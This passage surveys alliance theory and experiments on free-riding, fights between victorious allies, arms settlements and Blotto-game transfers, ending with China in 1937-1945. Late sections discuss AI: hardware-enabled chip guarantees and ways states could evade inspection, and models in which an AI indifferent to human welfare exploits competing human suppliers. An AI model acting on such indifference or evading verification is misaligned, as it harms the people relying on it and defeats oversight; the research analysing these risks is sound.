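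All these explanations concern a prize that no party owns yet. Allies who also want to keep what they already have can gain from an alliance without increasing returns, as in Niou and Zeigler's model.

### Experiments with victorious allies

An early version of *Brothers in arms* describes a direct test of holding back, with 240 students in Munich. In most sessions, two allies fought a single opponent for 450 tokens in each of 12 rounds, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round. Some allies split the prize equally if they won, while others had to fight over it. To see whether former allies fought each other less hard, Ke and colleagues also had 24 students fight in pairs for the same prize without having been allies first.

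The theory predicts that the allies will together spend 50 tokens against the opponent if they share and 18 if they must later fight each other. In the second half of the experiment, they spent about 148 tokens when they shared and 134 when they had to fight, a difference that was not statistically significant. People in contest experiments usually spend more than the theory predicts, perhaps because they enjoy winning, and this may have hidden any tendency to hold back. The students' own accounts fit the theory better. Of those who faced a later fight, 48 percent said they had tried to benefit from their partner's effort by spending less, compared with about 32 percent of those who shared.

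Former allies fought each other about as hard as strangers did. In the second half of the experiment, pairs of former allies together spent 76 percent of the prize on their fight, and pairs of strangers spent 80 percent.

The published article, *Brothers in arms* (2013), differs from the early version on both points. It finds that allies who expected to fight each other put less joint effort into beating the opponent and later fought harder than strangers did. The Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012) reports that the allies together put in only half of their opponent's effort, whereas in the early version, allies who shared put in slightly more than their opponent. The two versions probably rest on different data. They disagree on whether allies hold back, but neither finds that fighting side by side makes allies more lenient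 towards each other.

*Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* provides better evidence, because its victorious allies could split the prize instead of fighting over it. The 282 students played 24 rounds for the same 450 tokens. If only one ally chose to fight, a fight still followed nine times out of ten. Ke and colleagues compared an equal split with a 70-30 split, and drew lots for the larger share only after the alliance had won. Before the first fight, a peaceful victory was therefore worth the same on average under both splits.

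The unequal split more than doubled the frequency of fights, from 24 to 55 percent of victorious alliances. Fighting paid less than accepting even the smaller share, which was 135 tokens. A fight was worth 112.5 tokens to each ally even if both spent as the theory predicts, and they actually spent an average of 165 each, which left them with an average of 60. Many people apparently preferred a fair chance at the whole prize to a peaceful split that favoured their partner.

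Allies also seem to have expected these fights. Under the unequal split, each spent about 17 tokens less against the common opponent than the estimated 54 tokens each spent under the equal split. Since only the division rule changed, this is good evidence that expecting a quarrel weakens the common effort. But even under the unequal split, allies spent more than the 25 tokens each that the theory predicts for allies at peace.

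Promises of peace did not make fights between allies less frequent. In two further versions, the allies had to declare before the first fight whether they intended to split the prize or fight over it, and could change their minds later without penalty. When partners could see the declarations, 89 percent of allies promised to split. When only the experimenters could see them, 81 percent did. Allies fought each other after 25 percent of victories when declarations were public and 28 percent when they were private, compared with 24 percent when there were no declarations. Neither difference was significant. Average effort against the opponent did not change significantly either.

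The declarations still conveyed some information. People who saw their partner announce that they intended to fight cut their effort against the opponent by about 31 tokens. Those who privately planned to fight their partner spent about 40 tokens more against the opponent than those who planned to share, perhaps because they enjoyed fighting or cared more about winning. The member of an alliance who fights the enemy hardest could therefore also be the one most likely to turn on its partner.

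When the allies had contributed unequally, the larger contributor was more likely to start a fight. A player who had spent 50 tokens more than their partner was about 5 percentage points more likely to choose to fight. The same gap was associated with each side spending about 17 more tokens in the fight that followed. The players chose their own contributions, so these figures could partly reflect differences in temperament, but resentment of a partner who had contributed little is a plausible explanation.

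Real allies also choose their partners, which these experiments did not allow. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let players decide whether to ally in a three-player contest. Weakly motivated players wanted to join so that they could free-ride on strongly motivated ones, who preferred to stand alone. However, there was some evidence that choosing to ally made players try harder.

### Dividing the gains by contribution

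If free-riding and resentment both come from unequal contributions, an obvious remedy is to divide the gains in proportion to contributions. Boudreau and Sanders analyse this rule for two allies and a single adversary. An ally with arms x receives x/E of the prize if the alliance wins, so it expects to get x/(E + F). The same expression applies to arms that serve in both fights, and it leads to the same odds of 67 percent. The rule therefore gives allies the same incentive to arm as fear of a partner would, but without the second fight.

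It also makes the allies compete to contribute more, which pushes their arms above the united benchmark. They can avoid this by dividing half of the prize by contribution and half equally. If they divide a fraction s by contribution and the rest equally, their odds are (1 + s)/3, so an even split gives exactly the united benchmark, with odds of 50 percent and the largest combined net gain the allies can achieve. Niou and Zeigler's formula for the allies' odds is the same, with s replaced by K, the fraction of all resources that an ally can expect arms to distribute.

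Under proportional division, the allies expect the same net gain as in a three-way fight, so proportional division alone does not solve the alliance formation puzzle. Boudreau and Sanders therefore assume that an alliance also lowers costs, as when air support makes a ground attack cheaper. If cooperation cuts the cost of each unit of arms by 29 percent, the allies' chance of winning is 41 percent with an equal split and 83 percent with proportional division. With an equal split, the allies still free-ride, so their chance stays below 50 percent for any cost saving the model allows.

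They argue that NATO's history fits the theory. In 1967, the alliance moved from relying on nuclear deterrence to a strategy of measured conventional responses. The lopsided burden that Olson and Zeckhauser had found then disappeared for about 25 years, and members' benefits matched their spending more closely. Free-riding returned in the 2000s, after benefits and spending no longer matched as closely. The timing is suggestive, but the new strategy also made members' forces harder to substitute for one another, which could have reduced free-riding regardless of how the benefits were divided.

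It is also uncertain whether proportional division would prevent fights after victory. The largest contributors, who were the most likely to start a fight in the experiment by Ke and colleagues, would have less to resent. But the ally with the smaller share would still have to accept it, and many people in that experiment refused an unequal share. Those shares were assigned by chance, however, and people might be more willing to accept a difference their partner had earned.

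The rule also needs enforcement, since the stronger ally could take more than its share after the victory. Boudreau and Sanders suggest that allies might comply to preserve the alliance for future conflicts, or that a friendly superpower might force them to. Neither is likely to work well once the allies have eliminated their only common enemy, particularly if no stronger power remains.

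## How allies can agree to arm less against each other

Allies can stay at peace for decades and still spend heavily on guarding against each other. In an armed settlement, neither ally will accept less than it could expect to win by fighting, so weapons are valuable even if nobody fires them. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, distinguish this armed peace from complete disarmament, which they consider very difficult to achieve. They find it hard to name a state that has disarmed completely, apart from statelets such as Andorra and San Marino.

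### What a settlement saves

Garfinkel and Skaperdas give several reasons why armed parties would rather settle than fight. Fighting destroys output. Its result is also uncertain, and most people prefer half of something to an even chance of all or nothing. Fighting can also leave resources badly matched, as when a victor takes all the disputed land and the people who lived on it flee to the loser's remaining territory. But whether settling reduces arming depends on how the parties divide what they have.

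In the basic model, with a decisiveness of 1, if a fight would destroy half the output, the parties could instead divide the pool according to their odds of winning. They would still arm exactly as much as if they were going to fight, because the destruction would have halved both the value of winning a larger share and the value of the butter given up for another gun.

Alternatively, they could split the surplus, meaning that each gets what it would expect from a fight plus half of the output that peace saves. If φ is the fraction of output that would survive a fight, and p is a party's chance of winning, its share is

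φ × p + (1 − φ) / 2

When φ is one half, the parties divide half of the total according to their arms and split the other half equally. Each then puts φm / (φm + 1), or one third, of its resources into arms.

| | Open conflict | Settlement by odds of winning | Settlement that splits the surplus | Enforceable disarmament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms, as a fraction of resources | 50% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
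| Output before any fighting, as a fraction of resources | 50% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| What each party expects to end up with, as a fraction of its resources | 25% | 50% | 67% | 100% |

Settling by the odds doubles what each party ends up with, but only because nothing is destroyed. Splitting the surplus raises that amount by another third because the parties arm less. They still end up with a third less than they would if some authority could enforce disarmament.

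Under this rule, the parties arm less when a fight would be more destructive. They spend 47 percent of their resources on arms if a fight would destroy a tenth of the output, and 9 percent if it would destroy nine tenths. The same holds for allies with separate arms. In the example with two blocs and an adversary, if the blocs split the surplus and a fight between them would destroy half of what the alliance had won, the rivalry share falls from 50 to 30 percent and each bloc's expected payoff rises by a fifth.

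Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe how Anbarci and colleagues (2002) compared three bargaining rules. The more a rule depends on what each party could get by fighting, the more the parties arm. This suggests that a norm against threats could make both richer. The simplest such norm would be an equal split regardless of arms. If both parties were sure it would hold, neither would have a reason to arm.

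Whether a better-armed ally would respect the norm of equal division depends on how much output a fight would destroy. If a fight would destroy at least half, even an ally certain of victory could not get more than half by fighting. If it would destroy only a fifth, an ally would do better to fight once its chance of winning exceeded 62.5 percent, which takes more than five guns for every three the other has. The norm is therefore fragile between allies who could defeat each other with little destruction.

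Disarmament can also leave a poorer ally worse off. In the settlement that splits the surplus, both parties buy the same quantity of arms and each ends up with a third of their combined resources, even if one started out richer. A party that owns less than a third of those resources would therefore lose by disarming if each party then kept its own output. It would need compensation, which it could not force its partner to provide once it had disarmed.

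### When a longer future encourages restraint

Allies who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a partner that breaks an agreement. Suppose the two parties in the basic model each receive new resources R every period and agree to disarm. A party that secretly bought a few weapons could take nearly all the output for one period, gaining R. Its partner would then arm too, and both would spend half their resources on arms from then on. The cheat would lose R/2 in each later period, so cheating brings no net gain if the parties expect at least two more periods on average. For that, the chance that another period follows must be at least two-thirds in each period.

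Keeping some arms makes the agreement easier to sustain. If both parties hold arms worth 10 percent of their resources, a party that cheats does best by raising its own to about 35 percent. It gains only 0.31R in the first period and loses 0.4R in each later one, so the agreement now holds if the chance of another period is at least 43 percent. Allies who face an adversary usually have this protection already, because they would keep dual-use arms anyway.

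*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) reviews experiments on whether repetition makes people more cooperative. Early results were mixed, and a 1994 study of contributions to a shared good found only a small effect. Later work supports the idea more clearly. In an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when they were likely to meet again, and not just because they played more rounds.

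The threat of retaliation works only if the victim survives to carry it out. In the example, a party that loses everything in one period starts the next with its full resources, but a real state that has lost a war may have nothing left to retaliate with.

### When a longer future encourages a fight

If the loser never recovers, caring about the future can make war more attractive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas developed this argument in a 2000 article, and their survey presents a simple two-period version. The parties cannot make a binding agreement about future arms, so if they settle in the first period, they must arm again in the second, when they will bargain over the same resource. If they fight in the first period, the winner gets the resource in both periods and needs no arms in the second, but the damage from the war also lasts into the second period.

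Both sides prefer to fight if

φ > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λm/2)

where φ is again the fraction that survives a fight and λ is the weight they give to the second period. With m at 1, parties who care equally about both periods will fight if doing so destroys less than 20 percent of the resource. The limit is 14 percent if they give the second period half as much weight, and parties who do not care about it never fight. If there were many later periods, each like the second, the limit would approach a third.

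Each side in this model would rather take an even chance of losing everything than pay for an armed peace. Neither is misinformed, stronger than the other or in decline.

In the model by McBride and Skaperdas, the winner of a fight keeps the prize in every later round, and the fight destroys part of the prize only in the round when it happens. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a round, each side spends 10 a round on arms, and a fight would destroy 40. Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 20 on average in that round, but saves it 10 on arms in every later round. Both sides therefore expect to gain from fighting if they expect more than two further rounds. With these numbers, the same expectation that would sustain disarmament in the earlier example leads to war, because here the loser can't compete for the prize again.

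McBride and Skaperdas tested this in a laboratory. Participants chose between a certain payoff from settling and the uncertain result of a fight, and the experimenters varied the chance that the game would continue. People chose to fight more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially compared with games that were certain to end after one round. Participants did not choose how much to arm, so the experiment supports the argument about fighting but does not show that people arm more when the future matters more. However, Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite two theoretical models in which a longer future increases arming by parties who expect open conflict.

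Tingley found a similar pattern for a different reason. One player proposed how to divide a resource, and if the other refused, a costly lottery gave all of it to one of them. The players knew that the odds would later shift in favour of one side. That side could not credibly promise not to use its future strength, so the other had a reason to take the lottery while its own odds were better. Players ended up in the lottery more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially once they had gained experience. Allies whose strength is growing at different rates have the same problem.

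The First World War offers examples of both effects. Tingley mentions Robert Axelrod's argument that opposing units in the trenches became more cooperative because they faced each other for so long. Yet their states kept fighting long after it was clear that neither side would win quickly. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that they did so for the chance of eventually gaining lasting dominance. The difference fits the theory, since a single unit could hardly eliminate the one opposite, whereas victory for one alliance might settle who controlled Europe.

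Two sides may fail to reach an armed peace even if it would leave both better off. In *Trade openness and the settlement of domestic disputes*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015) model two groups that contest a country's land over an indefinite future. Open conflict is always an equilibrium, because a settlement requires both groups to agree, and a group that expects to be attacked gains nothing by offering one. Peace is an equilibrium only if neither group would profit from arming more heavily than expected and then attacking. They add that fighting could become less attractive if the loser could start another war, since the winner would have to keep arming.

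A fight may also be more destructive when the parties are better armed. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on the experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, argues that cooperation is more likely if larger arsenals make war more destructive. If so, cutting arms would have the drawback of making a fight between allies less frightening.

None of these models includes a common enemy, and adding one changes the calculation considerably. Suppose two allies have an even chance of beating an adversary, will lose everything if they fail, and cannot make separate deals with it. If fighting each other would reduce that chance to 40 percent, the fight would in effect destroy a fifth of what they have. By the two-period formula, that loss is enough to keep the peace between allies who value both periods equally, even if the fight did no other damage.

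This deterrent disappears once the allies have beaten the adversary. An agreement to limit internal arms is therefore easiest to keep during the war and most likely to fail after it, when the allies would need another way to enforce it. Promises alone are unlikely to be enough, since non-binding declarations of peaceful intent did not reduce fights between victorious allies in the experiments described earlier.

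### Preparing for the worst

In the basic model, two parties who both prepare for the worst arm less than two parties who correctly predict each other's actions. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) prove this in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, which studies people who treat every interaction as though one side's gain must be the other's loss. Such people might follow the maximin rule, which means choosing whatever gives the best result if the other side does its worst.

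The worst a partner can do in this model is to put all its resources, R, into arms. It then makes no butter, so the only output is what the cautious party itself produces. A party with arms g would keep

g / (g + R) × (R − g)

A party's worst-case payoff is largest when its arms spending, g, is (√2 − 1)R, or 41.4 percent of its resources. That payoff is only 17 percent of R. But if both parties follow this rule, their arms are equal, so they share the output equally and each ends up with 0.586R. In the usual equilibrium, each spends 50 percent of its resources on arms and ends up with 0.5R.

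The cautious party has less reason to arm against a fully armed partner, because the partner has no butter to capture and one more gun makes little difference against so many. Against a lightly armed partner, a few guns are enough to win most of the output. The incentive to arm is strongest when the partner puts exactly half of its resources into arms, which is also the usual equilibrium. A party that expects its partner to arm more or less than that will arm less itself.

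This restraint is nearly an equilibrium. A party that knew its partner would spend 41.4 percent on arms would do best by spending 49.6 percent, but it would end up only about 1 percent better off than if it had also followed the cautious rule. A cautious party also loses little against an ordinary partner that spends 50 percent, ending up with 0.492R instead of 0.5R.

The gain from caution is larger when three equal parties all fight each other. If each party assumes the other two will spend everything on arms, it spends 45 percent of its own resources on arms, compared with 67 percent in the usual equilibrium.

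The same rule may also reduce free-riding. In another model by Hargreaves Heap and Seven, two players each invest in a protective measure, and both are safe if either measure works. The worst case here is a partner who contributes nothing, so a cautious player invests as though it were alone. In one example based on their formulas, caution raises the chance that each player's measure works from 33 to 50 percent, and so raises the chance that both players are safe from 56 to 75 percent. When protection is very valuable relative to its cost, however, cautious players duplicate so much of each other's effort that they are worse off than ordinary players.

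The result holds for a party that wants to keep as much butter as possible in the worst case, but real defence planners may want never to be outgunned. A planner who tried to match the largest force a partner could build would put everything into arms, so it would be risky to expect the same restraint from such a planner.

### Restraint between states competing over AI

States that compete over advanced AI find it especially hard to trust each other, because one might gain a lead the others could never reverse. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They want to prevent a frightened rival from attacking, but two blocs allied against a third party could fear each other for the same reason.

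They consider two kinds of commitment. Costly signals either reveal a state's intentions or change its incentives. For example, a government that promises restraint in public would damage its reputation by breaking its word. Foreclosure guarantees make it difficult or impossible for a state to overwhelm its rivals even if it wants to.

Patell and Guest identify two weaknesses in costly signals. First, the penalty for breaking a promise must be larger than what an aggressive state could gain by breaking it. Otherwise, the state could pretend to be restrained until it had overwhelming AI capabilities, and the gains from those might be enormous. Second, the promise-breaker might not be punished. Voters might forgive a broken promise to a foreign rival if their country benefited, and other states, which usually punish such behaviour in later dealings, may no longer be able to. Retaliation fails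 here for the same reason as in the models where the loser is eliminated.

The other weakness is that intentions change. A sincere government may be replaced by an insincere one, and leaders may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

Reassuring signals are more likely to work if rivals doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to gain it, or that the United States would use it against them. A little reassurance might then be enough to avert a preventive war, but it would probably not be enough to end arming between allies. A bloc that sees a 10 percent chance of betrayal by its partner may not want to attack, but may still want to arm itself.

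Foreclosure guarantees do not depend on good intentions, but they could weaken the common defence, because an AI capability that could overwhelm an ally would probably also be useful against the adversary. It would be better to restrict whom a bloc can use the capability against. For example, Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave. If this worked, it would turn dual-use arms into external ones. But the partner would need some way of checking that the bloc was using the restricted model and had not secretly trained another.

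Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building such checks into AI chips. Each chip would carry a secure processor that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done and would do. States could use these claims to show they were following agreed rules on developing and using AI.

Both sides would have to trust the device itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design it together, justifying every choice to each other, or that each could supply its own security processor. With two processors, the device would lock down if they disagreed, so neither bloc could exploit a hidden weakness in the one it supplied. This might raise the cost of security from, say, 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. The blocs would still need a tamper-proof enclosure that both trusted, and physical defences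 are harder to verify than software.

The system would also need international inspectors in the factories, a register of chips and data centres, and intelligence agencies looking for violations. A state could try to get around it by tampering with chips, making unprotected ones in secret or stockpiling existing ones. Under one proposed safeguard, inspectors would thoroughly test one device in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. Training a powerful model in secret would take many compromised chips, but a single one might be enough to copy an existing model out of the system. The inspectors would have only a 0.1 percent chance of catching that chip, so the other safeguards would have to prevent this kind of theft.

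Aarne and Petrie assume that states can deter the violations they can detect by threatening to retaliate. The speed of detection is therefore crucial for allies. Halving the time it takes to discover a violation halves what a cheat can gain before being caught, which makes an agreement to limit arms easier to sustain. But if a secretly trained model gave one bloc a decisive advantage before its partner found out, it would be too late to retaliate.

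## How the adversary can exploit the rivalry

Italy was allied with Germany when the First World War began but later entered the war on the opposite side. Niou and Zeigler mention the case, although their model leaves out side-switching. If the adversary can offer the allies different terms, each ally must also prepare to face its partner's guns alongside the enemy's.

### Separate deals

Whether a bloc and the adversary gain from a separate deal depends on decisiveness. When decisiveness is 1, combining arms brings no advantage, as in Skaperdas's model of alliances, so they gain nothing by joining forces.

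At a decisiveness of 2, the adversary and a defecting bloc do gain by joining forces. In this example, everyone keeps the arms and output of the united benchmark: 0.125 of arms for each bloc, 0.25 for the adversary, and a total output of 0.5. While the alliance holds, it has even odds of winning, and each bloc expects 0.125. If one bloc changed sides, it and the adversary would win 90 percent of the time. Together they would expect 0.45 instead of 0.375, and the abandoned bloc's expected payoff would fall to 0.05. The adversary can therefore offer a defector part of the 0.075 gain, all of which comes from the other bloc.

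A bloc may doubt that the adversary would keep such a promise. Suppose it expects to fight the adversary as soon as they have won together, with a one in five chance of winning that second fight. Switching is then worth 0.09. A bloc that is sure of its partner would refuse, since the alliance is worth 0.125. But a bloc that is sure its partner is about to switch would rather go first, because being abandoned is worth only 0.05. If both approach the adversary and it picks one at random, each expects 0.07. With these numbers, a bloc does better by switching if it thinks its partner is more than about 64 percent likely to switch. Allies who distrust each other enough may therefore switch even when they expect the adversary to turn on them later.

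Niou and Zeigler suggest that an outsider has a reason to lure away a member of a quarrelling alliance. By their formulas, though, an adversary usually does better alone, at least if it only wants butter. When each state holds a third of the resources and the allies have an even chance of falling out, the adversary's expected payoff is 0.198, compared with at most 0.125 as a member of an alliance. It would gain by joining one only if its enemies' alliance had more than a 91 percent chance of collapsing. An outsider keeps everything it wins, and no partner free-rides on it. However, Niou and Zeigler set decisiveness at 1, a level at which changing sides brings no advantage in battle.

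### A peer or a stronger partner

A weak bloc may be able to choose between balancing, which means joining another weak bloc against the strongest power, and bandwagoning, which means joining the strongest power. In one of Niou and Zeigler's examples, a bloc with 30 percent of all resources chooses between a peer with 30 percent and a stronger partner with 40 percent. Whichever it turns down becomes the adversary. The chance of a falling-out is 50 percent with the peer and 25 percent with the stronger partner. The bloc still prefers the peer, because its expected payoff is 0.123 with the peer and 0.107 with the stronger partner.

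In another example, the chance of a falling-out is 95 percent with the peer and only 5 percent with the stronger partner. Niou and Zeigler report that the bloc now sides with the stronger partner. But under their payoff formula, the bloc does slightly better with the peer (0.113) than with the stronger partner (0.111). The stronger partner would be the better choice only if the chance of a falling-out with it were below about 1.6 percent.

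Their conclusion that weak parties should bandwagon only with friends therefore holds even more strongly than they claim. The weak bloc would expect 0.111 from a three-way fight. Joining the stronger power gives it more than that only if the chance of collapse is below about 5 percent, while allying with the peer does so at any chance of collapse short of certainty.

Trust matters so much because a weak bloc gains from a strong partner mainly by free-riding on it. Here the weak bloc spends 18 percent of its resources on arms if the alliance is certain to hold, and 34 percent if the alliance has a one-in-four chance of collapsing.

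The bloc also prefers the peer for a less convincing reason. In this model, an adversary with 40 percent of all resources buys about as many arms as one with 30 percent, so it is no more dangerous but has more butter to take. Even if both possible partners were fully trustworthy, the bloc would choose the peer, which yields 0.124 compared with 0.114 for the other partner. Real states usually balance against a strong power because they fear it, and this model hardly captures that fear.

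A weak state may also have no peer to ally with. In 1833, the Ottoman Empire allied with Russia, which it had fought ten times, because it desperately needed help against an Egyptian advance. In return, Russia gained influence over which foreign warships could pass through the Dardanelles. The two empires fought three more wars over the next 81 years.

### Defeating a divided side one part at a time

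*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) is an early attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to AI. By disempowerment, Park and Tegmark mean that AI systems replace human workers, who then lose their economic and political bargaining power. In their model, one movement wants to restrict AI to uses that help people work, and an opposing movement wants no such restrictions. The opponent is therefore made up of companies and people, and the AI itself is not a player.

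Each movement has a fixed total strength, divided equally among its parts. One part from each side fights at a time, and each part's chance of winning equals its share of the two parts' combined strength. After each battle, the front moves one step toward the losing side, and a movement loses when the front has passed through all of its parts. Suppose the opponent is united and twice as strong overall. By Park and Tegmark's formula, the human side wins 33 percent of the time if it is also united, 24 percent if it has two parts and 17 percent if it has three.

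Unity is provably best against a sufficiently strong opponent. Against a weak one, division can help. If the opponent has a quarter of the human side's strength, the human side wins 80 percent of the time when united and 86 percent when split in two, because the opponent must win more battles to overrun a divided side. The parts in this model never arm against each other, so division hurts them only because they fail to fight together. Real rivals would suffer this damage on top of what they spend arming against each other.

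Greater unity requires every member to agree and to pay a cost up front. With two parts and an opponent twice as strong, uniting raises the odds by 9.5 percentage points, so a member agrees only if victory is worth at least 10.5 times the cost. Park and Tegmark identify five kinds of members who would refuse:

- Myopic members care too little about the future benefits.
- Naive members underestimate the harm they would suffer in a defeat.
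- Defeatist members think the opponent is so strong that unity would hardly help. Someone who believed it to be 20 times as strong would require victory to be worth 44 times the cost.
- Complacent members think the opponent is too weak to be a threat.
- Collaborationist members expect to benefit if the opponent wins, and would refuse even if unity cost nothing.

Collaborationists are members who have, or believe they have, a separate deal. Because the model requires unanimity, the opponent can prevent unity by winning over just one member. That requirement probably exaggerates the danger, since the remaining members of a real coalition could unite without the defector.

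The evidence is thin. Park and Tegmark collect statements by AI executives that could encourage these attitudes, but acknowledge that the statements don't prove an intention to divide anyone. Only one of the three military campaigns they discuss involves a divided alliance. In 1796, Napoleon's 38,000 troops separated a combined force of 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians, made Piedmont surrender and then beat the Austrians. In the First Balkan War, the Ottoman Empire, a single state, lost to an alliance of four because it split its armies.

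### Competing to supply an AI

An adversary may need something from its opponents, which gives them leverage only if they do not undercut each other. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, proves a theorem about an AI that needs an input, such as labour or computer chips, and can get it from any one of several identical human groups. Each group names the payoff it wants in return. The AI does not care about the groups' welfare, so it buys from whichever asks for the least. The others get their disagreement payoff, which is what they would have without an agreement.

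If the chosen group received more than its disagreement payoff, any other group could ask for slightly less, make the sale and end up better off. The groups therefore undercut each other until the price falls to the disagreement payoff, and even the seller gains nothing from the sale. This holds however much the AI depends on the input.

For example, suppose an AI could produce 40 percent as much without human help as with it. It could then give people up to 60 percent of all resources and be no worse off than if it worked alone. Human groups competing to be its partner would get none of that gain. If several AIs competed for a single human partner, Mohseni shows that they would bid the human share up to 60 percent.

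Competition leaves the groups worse off than before AI only if their disagreement payoff is lower than what they used to have. Mohseni assumes it is lower, because the AI could fight them or outbid them for land, energy and materials. If the AI left everyone else alone, the competing groups would lose only the gains from trade. The theorem also assumes that one group can supply everything the AI needs. If the AI needed all of them, each could hold out for more.

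Mohseni's remedy is for the suppliers to control the input jointly. But each would gain by secretly selling at slightly below the agreed price, so rival blocs would need a way to enforce the agreement. A united seller might still get a poor price, since the price also depends on bargaining power.

The problem changes if only one ally controls what the AI needs. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite making up 5 percent of the population controls the input. Even if the AI cares nothing for people, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI can produce more than 92 percent as much without that input. The rest of the population becomes worse off much earlier, unless the AI cares a good deal about people, because Mohseni assumes that they have a weaker bargaining position and would lose more in a conflict. Likewise, a bloc with the only advanced chip factories might have little to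 fear from the AI, but its partner would have good reason to worry that the bloc would make a separate deal with the AI.

### Strengthening an ally to redirect the enemy

An enemy that fights two allies on separate fronts can concentrate on whichever front offers the better return, and the allies can sometimes exploit this. Colonel Blotto games, which date back to 1921, model two opponents who divide limited forces among several battlefields, where whoever sends more forces to a battlefield wins it. In the coalitional version, two players each fight the same adversary over separate sets of battlefields. The model includes no butter production, and the two players never fight each other.

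Suppose a player has forces X, its front is worth V, and the adversary sends forces Y against it. In the version that most of this research uses, the player can expect to win

V × X / (2Y) if X is at most Y, and V × (1 − Y / (2X)) if X is larger

The adversary sees both players' forces before it divides its own. *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) uses an example where one player has forces of 0.4 and a front worth 12, the other has forces of 1.2 and a front worth 10, and the adversary has forces of 1. The table shows the results if the better-armed player, the donor, gives some of its forces to the other.

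| | No transfer | Donor gives 0.2 | Donor gives 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's forces | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Donor's forces | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Adversary's forces against the recipient | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Adversary's forces against the donor | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| What the recipient wins | 3.16 | 4.24 | 10.16 |
| What the donor wins | 9.00 | 9.24 | 4.83 |

Both players benefit when the donor gives 0.2 units of force to the recipient. Before the transfer, the adversary outnumbers the recipient almost two to one, and an additional unit of force is worth 4.17 to the adversary on either front. The transfer makes the recipient's front more closely contested, so an additional unit is then worth 6.25 there and 5 on the donor's front. The adversary therefore moves forces from the donor's front to the recipient's, which leaves the donor facing 37 percent less enemy force after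 giving up a sixth of its own.

A donor that gives more than about 0.47 leaves its own front less protected, relative to its value, than the recipient's, so the adversary shifts its attack to the donor.

Allies rarely know exactly how strong anyone is. Hakobyan and colleagues assume that the adversary knows everyone's forces, while the allies know only that their estimate is within some margin of the truth. By their formulas, a small enough transfer in the example is certain to help both allies as long as their estimate of the adversary's forces is off by less than 24 percent. If the adversary were weaker than estimated by more than that, it would already be sending everything against the recipient, and the donor would have nothing to gain. If the allies are instead uncertain about each other's forces, the margin is 74 percent. Hakobyan and colleagues also prove that for any margin below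 100 percent, a transfer is sure to help both allies under some combinations of forces and fronts, though these combinations may not be common.

Shah, Paarporn and Marden (2024), in *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games*, find that a transfer can sometimes benefit both players even when only a fraction of it arrives. By their condition, at least 55 percent must arrive for both to benefit in the example above. If nothing arrives, the donor has only reduced its own forces, and the two can never both gain.

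### When the recipient is also a rival

These results depend on each player caring only about its own front, as Paarporn and Marden (2026) state in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*. A rival also has to consider what its partner might do with the forces it receives. In the example, the donor gains 0.25 by giving 0.2, but its advantage over its partner falls from 3:1 to 5:3.

If the allies later fight over everything they have won, using the same forces and with a decisiveness of 1, the transfer lowers the donor's chance of winning from 75 to 62.5 percent. The transfer is then worth making only if the chance of such a fight is below about 26 percent.

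The transfer is riskier still if the recipient might switch sides. If the recipient took its forces to the adversary's side and joined an attack on the donor, the donor would win 3.1 on its own front, compared with 4.3 if it had given nothing. The donor should therefore refuse to give the 0.2 if it thinks the chance of defection is above about 18 percent. Even if the recipient only made a separate peace, the adversary could send everything against the donor, who would then win 5.0 instead of 5.8.

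Smaller transfers are safer. If the only danger is a later fight between the allies, the donor can gain from a very small transfer as long as the chance of that fight is below about 44 percent. The donor could also give things that are hard to turn against it, such as fortifications on the recipient's front or ammunition that the recipient will soon use up. The adversary must be able to see this help, or it has no reason to move its forces.

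*Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2023) considers players who can hand over battlefields as well as forces. A state could similarly take over the defence of part of its ally's territory instead of arming that ally. But the ally would then have a rival's army on its soil and would need to trust that army to leave.

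## What real allies have spent on guarding against each other

In late 1943, while China was at war with Japan, its government kept about 400,000 soldiers around territory held by the Communists, who were nominally its allies. Arms held against an ally can rarely be measured this directly, because governments seldom announce that a force exists to watch a partner, and most forces could also fight the common enemy. Greece and Turkey provide less direct evidence. Both were NATO members, yet they spent much of the Cold War preparing to fight each other. In both cases, rivalry seems to have used far fewer resources than the models predict when arms against an ally are as decisive as arms against the common enemy.

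### China, 1937 to 1945

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists and Mao Zedong's Communists had fought a civil war for most of the decade before Japan's full-scale invasion in July 1937. In the months before the invasion, they negotiated over the size of the Communist army. Chiang first offered to support 3,000 men and eventually accepted 45,000, and his government began to subsidise them. But the Communists refused to let him appoint the army's officers or remove its commanders.

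By 1939 the Communists and Nationalists were clashing over taxes and territory. The Communists lost about a quarter of the land and people in their main base area, in the northwest. To make up for this, they withdrew troops from the front in Shanxi province, officially to defend the Yellow River against the Japanese. They used this force, which grew to 18,000 men, to take over a richer district that Nationalist officials had governed. The government could only protest that the force had retreated without permission. In 1940, after the two sides had roughly agreed on the base area's borders, the Nationalists sealed it off with blockhouses, moats and walls.

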